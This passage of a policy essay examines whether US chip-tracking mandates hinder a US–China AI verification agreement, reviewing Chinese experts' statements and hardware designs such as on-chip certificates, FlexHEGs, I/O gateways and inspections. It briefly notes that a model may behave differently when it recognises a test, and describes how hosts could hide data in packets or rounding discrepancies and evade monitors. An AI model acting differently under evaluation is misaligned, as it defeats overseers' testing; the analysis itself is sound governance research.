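Coverage would be higher if China bought American chips freely. But if the Act had been in force and Chinese companies had bought all of the roughly 750,000 H200s that Washington licensed, only about 29 per cent of the country's computing power would have been covered, even with every chip reporting. The 80,000 to 96,000 H200s that Nvidia may have sold in its third quarter would have brought coverage to 4 or 5 per cent.

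China's plans would lower coverage over time. Fortune reports that Beijing is allocating about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) to build data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80 per cent of core technologies such as chips. If that 80 per cent minimum applied to computing power, coverage in the new data centres would be at most 20 per cent, even if every foreign chip reported. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory could force Beijing to accept more foreign chips than it plans to. If it doesn't, an agreement meant to cover most of China's computing power would have to include checks on Chinese-designed chips.

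### Chinese computing abroad

The largest entry in the table is computing power that Chinese companies use outside China, especially in Southeast Asia, by renting it or having partners build data centres for them. ChinaTalk's estimate for this category is also its least certain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The category includes a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that ByteDance uses with the American company Oracle.

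The offshore chips that Chinese companies use matter more to an AI agreement than one would expect from their number. Practitioners whom Graylin and colleagues met in Shanghai said that training of the most advanced Chinese models still relies largely on Blackwell-class chips that companies use through offshore partners. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use offshore chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data back and forth. The practitioners' account is more convincing. A training run needs fast connections between the chips in a data centre, but the engineers directing it can be thousands of kilometres away.

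Much of the computing that the parties to an agreement would most want to check is therefore on American chips, in countries where a US tracking mandate would apply. Location verification would work well there. If all the offshore chips reported, 36 per cent of the computing power available to Chinese companies would have a verified location. But the reports would not show which chips had Chinese users, which is what the parties would need to know.

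Identifying the users takes customer records, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to make companies keep track of those users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the aim as stopping companies from getting around export controls through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in US chip rules. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a leading developer uses. Data centres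 that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

If the rule works, some Chinese computing will probably move home. Tang and Tran warned months earlier that closing off remote access could push companies towards buying hardware, including on the black market. This would make verification harder. A training run in Johor uses chips that Nvidia can locate, in the data centre of a company that has a contract with the customer. The same run in China would use Huawei chips or smuggled Blackwells, and no foreign company would have a record of it.

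Even the existing records are mostly inaccessible. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what percentage of their computing power served companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

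## What Chinese experts and officials say about verifying AI agreements

An agreement that covered Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's would need China's consent. Recent statements by Chinese experts and officials offer little support for the claim that China would withhold it because US chip tracking had discredited hardware verification. The experts mostly object to rules that the US writes alone, and one of them, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University, argues for verification. However, they are writing about AI models and diplomacy rather than chips, and none of them speaks for the government. Officials have endorsed dialogue and human control of AI but have not explained how either country would check on the other.

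### Dong Ting's case for verification

Dong's essay came out on 13 August 2026, when Congress was already considering including the Chip Security Act in the defence bill. Dong thinks China and the United States should cooperate before they rebuild trust, contrary to the common view that trust should come first, because Cold War arms control began without it. The United States and the Soviet Union used seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections so that neither had to rely on the other's good intentions.

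For AI, Dong proposes several kinds of evidence. Before a model's release, third parties would run repeatable tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing attack code or deceiving people. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Mathematical proof could sometimes settle whether code written by a model works as intended. Cryptography could prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing the model's data or its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

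In a tamper-evident record, each entry usually includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the match with the next. An inspector who already holds a copy of the latest fingerprint can then detect the change. But the record would not show that a developer had trained a forbidden model on a second cluster and logged nothing there. To find that cluster, inspectors would need some way of accounting for chips, electricity or data centres, and Dong discusses none of these.

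Dong does acknowledge other limits: AI models are opaque, developers update them rapidly, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Dong therefore wants AI verification to be as adversarial as arms control, which assumes that states may try to cheat. A government that accepted this would have to let outsiders look for cheating, which is a much bigger commitment than agreeing to talk.

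Dong also accepts that both governments have a legitimate complaint. Beijing can't separate an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. Washington gets little reassurance from a safety pledge that outsiders can't check, even if it is sincere. Dong proposes that scientists from China, the United States, Europe, Singapore and elsewhere decide together what to test and what evidence to require.

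Dong is a fellow at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, not an official. In the same essay, Dong accuses Washington of using safety language to make export controls look respectable, but does not oppose verification. This suggests that distrust of American motives does not naturally lead to opposition to verification.

### Conditions and smaller agendas

Other Chinese experts published their views around the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026. Concordia AI summarises several of these views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), and cautions that they help shape the Chinese debate but are not government policy.

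Cai Cuihong, deputy director of an AI governance centre at Fudan University, set the clearest condition when she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks for risk assessment, technology review or compliance "defined unilaterally by the US". The Chip Security Act would be such a framework, but her wording does not rule out ones that China helps to write. She does support mutual exchanges on safety incidents, model evaluation methods and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

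Her worry had some basis. According to Fudan University, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said around the time of the summit that Washington would put American best practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world".

Cai also wants narrow cooperation that covers cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control over autonomous systems, and red lines in nuclear command. She warns against using AI security as a reason to treat civilian AI, open-source models and cloud services as security matters. That warning could be harder to reconcile with hardware verification than her objection to unilateral rules. Commercial developers and cloud companies run many of the largest AI clusters, so an agreement on training runs would have to cover the civilian computing she wants to protect, whoever designed the equipment.

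Xiao Qian, deputy director of the centre where Dong works, has more modest aims. Concordia AI reports that she calls a sweeping US–China framework "unrealistic". Her proposals, none of which needs an inspector or a verification device, are technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. One of her concerns is that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

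In 2024, China and the United States affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, also at the Tsinghua centre, would extend this principle to other nuclear powers. He would also have countries agree on red lines for AI in nuclear command systems, because he considers a total ban unrealistic. Checking such red lines could mean examining some of China's and the United States' most secret computers, so a limit on commercial training runs might well be easier to verify.

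Xiao and Sun's caution is weak evidence that they oppose verification, because they may only doubt that a broader deal is possible yet, as many supporters of verification do. Dong, Xiao and Sun are also a small sample of Chinese opinion, and all three work at the same centre.

The best support for the discrediting claim comes from three research assistants at Cai's centre, who wrote Fudan University's account of the May summit. They call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. If Chinese officials agree, American chip policy could affect how they judge American proposals on AI safety. The research assistants object to Washington's unilateral testing of H200s and its demand for a share of the revenue, but they also see willingness in China to discuss AI safety. None of their complaints are about verifying an agreement.

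### Objections to control, purpose and intrusion

Chinese critics make several objections to American rules, with different consequences for an agreement. One is about who designs the mechanism, holds its keys and judges the results. Another is that safety checks are really a way to hold back Chinese companies. A third is to any outside scrutiny of Chinese data centres, and it would apply even if the equipment were jointly designed and the purpose were honest.

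In recent months, Chinese officials have mostly complained about the purpose of US AI policies. On 24 September, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries should each use their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Xinhua's readout. On 16 November, when asked about an AI supply chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups, China News Service reported.

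| Speaker | Speaks for the state? | Control | Purpose | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong Ting | No | Objects to standards set by US institutions | Objects to safety terms that serve industrial policy | Accepts independent checks that protect weights and trade secrets |
| Cai Cuihong | No | Objects to frameworks that the US defines alone | Objects to using security to restrict civilian AI | Accepts mutual exchanges on incidents and evaluation |
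| Fudan's research assistants | No | Object to unilateral US chip testing | Object to the US taking revenue from China's computing build-up | No stated view |
| CAC, July 2025 | Yes | Raised US plans for tracking and the risk of remote shutdown | No stated view | No stated view |
| Xi Jinping, September 2026 | Yes | No stated view | Objects to the two countries guarding against each other | No stated view |
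| Mao Ning, November 2026 | Yes | No stated view | Objects to exclusive groups | No stated view |

Designing verification equipment jointly could answer objections about who controls it, but Beijing could still be suspicious of how the data would be used. If inspectors from both countries counted the chips in Chinese data centres with equipment both had helped to build, the count could reveal which companies held smuggled Nvidia chips, and American prosecutors would want that list. Beijing could therefore refuse the inspection even if it fully trusted the equipment. The agreement could forbid using the data for export enforcement, but Beijing would have to believe that Washington would keep this promise, and years of American location checks aimed at smuggling to China would make that harder. If tracking mandates do damage the prospects of an agreement, this is probably the most likely way.

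Nobody in the table rejects outside scrutiny altogether. But these officials were not responding to a proposal to inspect Chinese data centres, so their statements give little reason to expect Beijing to accept such scrutiny. Chinese specialists may also have discussed chip-level checks, favourably or not, in technical or military journals that foreigners seldom read.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects encouraging statements by Chinese officials and experts up to April 2026 to show China's willingness to cooperate, but none of the quotations mentions chips or checking compliance with an agreement. MIRI wants an international agreement and would have had good reason to include an endorsement of verification. The closest statement is from Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who told the Security Council in 2023 that AI needed more "detection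 and evaluation" throughout its life cycle. Zhang also wanted humanity to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Two years later, the CAC raised remote shutdown as a danger of American chips. The two positions are compatible if Beijing mainly cares about who can shut the systems down.

Chinese officials often propose that the United Nations help govern AI. MIRI quotes a 2023 foreign ministry initiative that supported discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI. In September 2026, the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, again called for the UN to have a central role and said China was willing to continue its AI dialogue with the United States, Xinhua reported. Beijing might accept UN inspectors more readily than American ones. But Washington would have to accept them too, and Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety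 cooperation* (2026) that Trump rejected global regulation of AI in November.

### An unofficial dialogue in Beijing

Experts and former officials from the two countries also discuss ideas in unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues, without committing their governments. One group met in Beijing in October 2025, three months after the CAC summoned Nvidia. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association. The group's joint recommendations appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025).

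The group suggested that both governments consider "leveraging technological tools to trace supply chains" so that civilian goods, including semiconductors and rare earths, could clear borders faster and with lower compliance costs. The proposal was tentative, and tracing a shipment through customs is much less intrusive than having a chip report its location for years. Still, it suggests that the Chinese participants did not object in principle to tracing goods when the tracing applied to both countries' exports and made trade easier.

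The group also advised both countries to ensure that 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, has safeguards against providers that extract data or degrade performance. These are much the same dangers as backdoors and kill switches, but here American and Chinese participants proposed a rule for both sides.

On AI, the participants thought compatible methods of evaluation were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards. They also recommended that leading AI laboratories and safety experts hold a dialogue on loss of control, protected from disputes between the governments. They noted that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean both "safety" and "security", so the two sides may use the same term for different problems. They did not propose a way to verify an AI agreement.

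In its conclusion, the group calls rebuilding trust the "primary prerequisite" for cooperation, whereas Dong rejects the idea that trust must come first. If the group is right, a tracking mandate that reduces trust would also delay an agreement. If Dong is right, distrust is a reason to build verification, and a mandate would do serious harm only if it also made joint work on the equipment impossible.

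### Official talks from May to November 2026

After the May summit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold an AI dialogue but gave no details of its scope. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested a broader agenda, urging the two countries to "check brakes before setting off", according to Concordia AI.

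The first talks took place in September, during trade negotiations in New York. The state broadcaster CCTV reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led them. The commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, outside that mechanism. Putting trade negotiators in charge may have made the talks easier to restart, but it also makes AI safety harder to separate from disputes over tariffs and chips.

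Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, an American think tank, said he understood that the channel was already operating.

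The result closely resembles what Xiao proposed in May. An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it relies on each government to answer honestly and gives neither a way to check the other's answers.

In October, Beijing Daily reported that Mao Ning declined to say when the next round would take place or whether senior officials would attend, and referred the question to the responsible Chinese authorities. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange is the closest the announced agenda comes to verification. It could help each side understand the other's test results, but would not let either test the other's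 models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's readout. Trump named AI among the areas for more cooperation. The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese readout contains only the general principle of human control. Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) include no method for checking the military promise.

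It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column published by the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, still described the round as set for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may have treated their discussions in Shenzhen as the round. Xinhua's September announcement and its readout from Shenzhen do not mention verification, and it is unclear whether either side has raised it in private.

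### Talks while the tracking bill was pending

The dialogue progressed while Congress was advancing the Chip Security Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March, and Trump and Xi agreed to start the dialogue in May. The Chinese embassy denounced the three chip bills in July, yet He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent in September. The new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on the day Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. These events are good evidence against any version of the discrediting claim in which American chip policy makes Beijing refuse to discuss AI risks at all.

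China's continued participation in the AI dialogue is weak evidence about whether it would accept verification. Talking about AI risks gives American inspectors no access to Chinese data centres, so Beijing could continue the dialogue without giving up much. It also had other reasons to keep talking, including an unresolved tariff truce. The tracking bill had not become law, and Chinese officials may have expected the White House, which opposed it, to stop it. It is unclear whether China would have offered more than an incident channel without the bill.

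American reluctance also makes China's position hard to judge. As long as Washington is not proposing binding limits, Beijing can praise human control of AI without deciding whether to let anyone verify it. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews. Some American specialists also doubt that the two countries are ready for formal limits. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage. "The short answer is no," he replied, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He cited the two countries' different views of the risks and a lack of the necessary data.

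Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If Congress has passed the Chip Security Act by then, Beijing will have to decide whether to continue the AI dialogue with a tracking mandate in force. An American offer to test verification equipment jointly would reveal more about China's position, because Beijing would have to accept or refuse.

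## Which verification designs require China to trust US-made chips

China's distrust of American chips would be a serious obstacle to some kinds of hardware verification and almost irrelevant to others. Under an agreement, China would worry that equipment used for American checks in China might leak secrets or shut its computers down, and that reports from American data centres might be false. Buying Huawei chips would help only with the concerns about checks in China. American data centres would still run mostly on Nvidia chips, so China would have to trust those chips' reports in any design that relied on them.

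*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors. Four include checks by functions inside the AI chip, but those four also include checks by separate equipment, which they could fall back on if China refuses to rely on Nvidia's chips. Four of the eight, though not the same four, include kill switches, which Beijing would probably find much harder to accept.

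### Functions inside the AI chip

On-chip verification needs little extra equipment because the chipmaker builds the functions in, and some of them already exist. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a chip can attest to its identity and can also use confidential computing, which seals off an area inside the chip and proves which code is running there.

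*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, describes how chips could help check an agreement by signing a certificate for each piece of work. The certificate would state, for example, which code and data produced a model. The chips would run only approved system software, so that their owner could not switch the certificates off. The inspecting country would check the signatures and compare the certificates with the agreement's rules.

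Anyone who relies on such a certificate has to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it, and the chip's ability to protect its secret key from its owner. Baker and colleagues say untrusted suppliers are a particular problem between the United States and China. They also found that security hardware has a mixed record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version of the Trusted Platform Module, which had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

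The United States would have the same problem with Huawei. Suppose both countries promise to report every large training run, with Washington receiving certificates signed by Huawei chips and Beijing receiving ones signed by Nvidia chips. Each government could order its own company to keep copies of the secret keys or to leave certain work out of the record, and each knows that the other could. Even if China trusted Nvidia completely, Washington would still have no good reason to accept the Chinese certificates. On-chip verification therefore faces this obstacle with or without American tracking mandates.

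The mandates could still deprive the two countries of a useful shortcut: on-chip checks, which show a chip's work directly, whereas outside equipment has to infer it. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security functions of current and next-generation AI chips are robust, but say existing ones may turn out to be good enough. In a crisis, two governments might accept imperfect certificates until they had something better, and Beijing would be less likely to do so if it saw chip security as an American enforcement tool. The loss would be limited inside China, where at most about a quarter of existing computing power could come from US-designed chips that report.

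The shortcut is also not fully available yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates remote attestation as a near-term option, but it describes the functions a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering of how much computing has been done, as still in research and development.

### Secure processors that enforce agreed rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would move the security functions into a separate processor attached to each AI chip. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a processor that monitors the information going into and out of the chip and blocks computations that break the rules, such as a training run above an agreed size. A protective enclosure surrounds the hardware, and tampering permanently disables the chip. The processor checks compliance locally, so it doesn't have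 to send a foreign government details of the chip's work.

Firmware updates could change the rules only if a quorum of the parties approved. This partly answers the Chinese worry that an American company could add malicious code in an update. Washington could not tighten the rules alone if every quorum had to include China. But if the other members could outvote China, Beijing would be accepting that they could disable chips in its own data centres without its consent.

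FlexHEGs are probably the design China is most likely to distrust by association with the tracking mandates. Ammann, who helped develop the idea, and Hastings-Woodhouse present both FlexHEGs and the Chip Security Act's location checks as "hardware-enabled mechanisms". They want FlexHEGs to be open-source and under multilateral control, which the Act's mechanisms would not be. But a suspicious Chinese official might see little difference between a device that reports a chip's location to Americans and one that can stop the chip from working.

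The trust required of China would depend largely on who made the processor. Adapting an existing American security chip would be quickest, but would require the most trust from China. Aarne and Petrie expect that commercial designs would often not be secure enough anyway, because chip companies rush to release products and buyers can't easily judge security. They suggest starting from open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a published design for a root of trust. Even a published design can hide a subtle weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. This suspicion is one reason wary governments might insist on a joint design.

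Another proposal is for each bloc to make the protective enclosures for the other's chips. China and the United States would then each have a strong incentive to build enclosures that the other couldn't open. Swapping production in this way wouldn't work for the processor, because its maker could hide a flaw that let it restrict the other side's chips.

Aarne and Petrie's option of using two processors, one from each bloc, would make it much harder for either bloc to falsify a report. But the device locks if the processors' outputs differ, so a Chinese data centre would depend on the American processor to keep giving correct answers. An American processor with a hidden trigger could stop the AI chip by giving a wrong answer. The comparison also needs an enclosure that both sides trust, which might mean putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplication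 might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the chip's cost, which is probably a smaller problem than the lock.

In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that engineers could design and test one version of a FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But Baker and colleagues record only $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed FlexHEGs among the mechanisms most in need of research investment.

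### Monitoring devices and a mutually verified data centre

Harack and colleagues propose that each country install simple, narrow-purpose monitoring devices in its AI data centres. The two countries would also set up a mutually verified data centre, which both trust to check confidential records without revealing them. The AI chips would not have to verify their own work, so Huawei's and Nvidia's could both stay in use.

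The most detailed recent design for the monitoring part comes from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would work as follows, with China as the host:

1. All traffic between the AI chips and the outside world passes through a gateway, which calculates a digital fingerprint of each batch of data.
2. The gateway sends only the fingerprints to the American inspectors. A passive glass splitter gives China a copy of the same signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
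3. China keeps the original data.
4. The inspectors later pick fingerprints at random, and China has to supply the matching data to the secure checking facility.
5. Computers in the facility re-run the work to see whether it produces the recorded results, and check whether it broke any rules.

The fingerprints stop China from altering the data afterwards, and the inspectors don't need to check much of it. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, inspectors who check 3,200 at random have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however large the data centre is.

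The gateway must also scrub the traffic, because a dishonest host could hide messages in unused parts of network packets. It does this partly by overwriting those parts with random numbers. If one country chose the numbers alone, it could hide messages in them too, so each country commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

Neither country has to trust the other's processors, because each relies on its own and on optical parts simple enough for both to inspect. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, applies the same principle to the checking facility. It treats chips from outside a country as "always untrusted, even if inspected", so the facility would contain at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the host, one by the inspecting country and one by a third party. All three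 would re-run the same sample, and no result would leave the building unless their outputs matched. A mismatch would lead to an investigation but, unlike the FlexHEG lock, would not stop the host's AI chips.

Baker and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement, in which the inspecting country supplies and runs the computers that do the checking, while the host country controls everything that leaves the room they are in. China would have to let American chips process some of its secrets, but it would rely on its own walls, cables and guards to keep those secrets from getting out.

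China could even use Nvidia chips it distrusts to check American work. Cankaya suggests giving the chip the inputs of a computation but not the result the Americans declared. A small Chinese-made processor would then compare the two results. Without the declared result, a compromised chip could match it only by doing the computation correctly.

This design depends least on trust between the two countries' chipmakers, but nobody has shown that it works at full scale. Cankaya and colleagues simulated the gateway's traffic scrubbing in software, at about 39 megabits per second. A typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, although other researchers have built comparable filters that run at that speed. Cankaya's group thinks a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

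The largest known leak is through the AI models' output. Re-running a model may not reproduce its output exactly, because chips round numbers differently, and a cheating host could hide data in the small discrepancies that inspectors tolerate. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the computations exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage, and some developers can already do this under fixed conditions.

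The gateway also has to be the only way for data to get out. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that network taps must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. A hidden radio transmitter, or a signal sent through the power lines, would bypass them. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, so it would not protect China from a backdoor in Nvidia chips it already owned, though China runs that risk with or without an agreement.

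Harack and colleagues expected that it would take five years of serious effort to make rules on data centre computing verifiable. Baker and colleagues expected that states would be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until research made substantial progress.

Two pilots were under way in 2026. Amodo is building one with network taps and re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the other, which starts with two servers holding 16 H100s. Lucid Computing calls its system "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and says nobody has worked out how to scale it to 100,000 chips. The system also relies on the H100s' own attestation to show which model they have loaded, so that part has the same trust problem as other on-chip checks. Both pilots use Nvidia servers, so neither will show how well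 the methods work on Huawei's chips.

### Inspections and observation from outside

Some checks need no new functions in the chips. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start doing this immediately, and that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. An inspector can count Huawei chips as easily as Nvidia's. China would have to trust the inspectors and their cameras not to spy, but host officials could accompany the inspectors, as they have long done in nuclear arms control, which would partly address this concern.

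Counting chips doesn't show what they have computed. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse contrast this with uranium, because inspectors can measure its enrichment to tell whether it could be used in weapons, while computations leave no such physical trace.

Inspectors could still restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to users, but not the large amounts of data that training across many groups requires. This would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and both countries could check the cables.

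States can observe some things without access to each other's data centres. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI combined satellite images with permits and company documents and located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers could find more. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, but are unsure how well they would work, because a violation might involve only a few loyal people.

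Most of the designs that require little trust in American chips require more access to Chinese data centres. A chip that reports its location can reveal only a rough area and requires no site visits, whereas a gateway requires guards, cameras and regular inspection of the building. If distrust of US chips rules out on-chip checks, American negotiators will have to ask for more intrusive checks, which Beijing might refuse for reasons unrelated to chips. In this way, tracking mandates could make even off-chip verification harder to agree on.

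### Searching chips for hidden functions

On-chip verification and FlexHEGs would be easier for China to accept if it could prove that a chip had no hidden functions. A manufacturer could publish the design, and Chinese engineers could take finished chips apart layer by layer, photograph them and compare the photographs with the design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem.

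Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in every 1,000, chosen at random. If a saboteur has slipped in *n* compromised devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

chance of catching one = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

With 1,000 compromised devices the chance is 63 per cent, and with 100 it is less than 10 per cent. These figures assume that the test always recognises a compromised device. If it recognises only half of them, the 63 per cent falls to 39 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against large-scale cheating but a weak one against theft, since a single compromised device may be enough to steal a model.

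Chinese state media alleged that the H20 contained a backdoor. If Nvidia had built one into every chip, inspectors could use any chip as a sample, but they would still have to recognise the backdoor. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can alter a chip by changing only the traces of other elements mixed into its silicon. This adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, and Cankaya describes it as nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya also notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

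*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available checks from design to production and finds that no single one gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, concentrating on the most important chips and using neutral third parties as verifiers. This approach could work for a small security processor made under joint supervision, but it would be much harder for an AI chip, which is far more complex and whose designer wants to keep its trade secrets.

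The ratings below are judgements of how much Chinese distrust of US-made chips would weaken each design, with China as either host or inspector.

| Design | Who supplies the critical part | Exposure to distrust of US chips | Access needed to Chinese data centres | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip certificates and location checks | The AI chip's designer | High | Little | Basic attestation exists |
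| FlexHEG adapted from a US security chip | A US company | High | Some | In research |
| FlexHEG with a joint design or parts from both sides | Both countries | Medium | Some | In research |
| Monitoring devices with a mutually verified data centre | Each country, for itself | Low | Extensive | Small pilots |
| On-site inspections and slower connections | Inspectors, with simple equipment | Very low | Extensive | Inspections could start at once |
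| Satellites and intelligence | Each country, for itself | None | None | Available now |

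## Whether a tested mechanism must come before a mutual agreement

Governments could start inspecting data centres now, but the methods for checking what chips compute are still being researched or tested in small pilots. The precondition argument is that no agreement can rely on these methods until somebody has shown that they work. The version of this argument that most favours a US tracking mandate has four steps.

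1. A government will not give up an advantage in AI for a promise it can't check.
2. A check is reliable only after large-scale use against people who are trying to defeat it.
3. Export enforcement provides both the scale and the cheats.
4. The United States should therefore require tracking now, so that a later agreement can use the proven methods.

### Who makes the argument

No author appears to defend all four steps. Baker and colleagues support the first when they write that "one-sided restraint could put states at a strategic disadvantage". Scher and Thiergart write that effective verification "could be a catalyst for international agreements". This is a weaker claim, because a catalyst speeds up something that could happen without it. Avellar and Grunewald come closest to the third step when they describe export controls as "an opportunity to test the mechanisms" that broader AI agreements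 could use.

Other authors want early research but don't tie it to export enforcement. O'Gara and colleagues think researchers should create tools that governments "can choose to use (or not use)" later. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that a US government AI project include a team to develop verification technology and seek international collaboration on standards.

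The best reason for haste comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely enough. Meanwhile, chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated, and hardware controls depend on that concentration. This is a strong reason to start work soon, but a research programme would achieve that as well as a mandate would.

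### The dispute over untested technology

Trade associations want chip tracking technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Chip Security Act takes effect, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. Supporters of the bill accuse the industry of using this demand to block it. The Fund calls the demand a Catch-22, because the associations resist deployment and then treat the lack of it as proof that the technology fails.

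The complaint is fair, because no new safeguard could ever be deployed if it had to be validated first and only global deployment counted as validation.

But the Fund also argues that the technology is ready. It points to working prototypes on H100 chips and to Nvidia's statement that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". If so, the United States doesn't need a mandate to learn whether location checks are possible. The prototypes don't establish whether smugglers could defeat the checks, but exporters could test that in stages. They could enrol a few thousand chips, pay experts to try to cheat, and enrol more if the experts fail. The Fund dismisses a further feasibility study as unnecessary delay, but deployment would begin with the first stage of this trial.

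### What a mandate would test

Exporters and American officials would learn a good deal from a mandate about running a large registry, and an agreement would probably need a similar one. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of hardware failures. At that rate, a registry of 500,000 chips would need 2,250 corrections a year for failures, plus more for any resales. The agency enforcing the mandate would also learn how quickly its records go out of date and how often legitimate chips fail identity checks.

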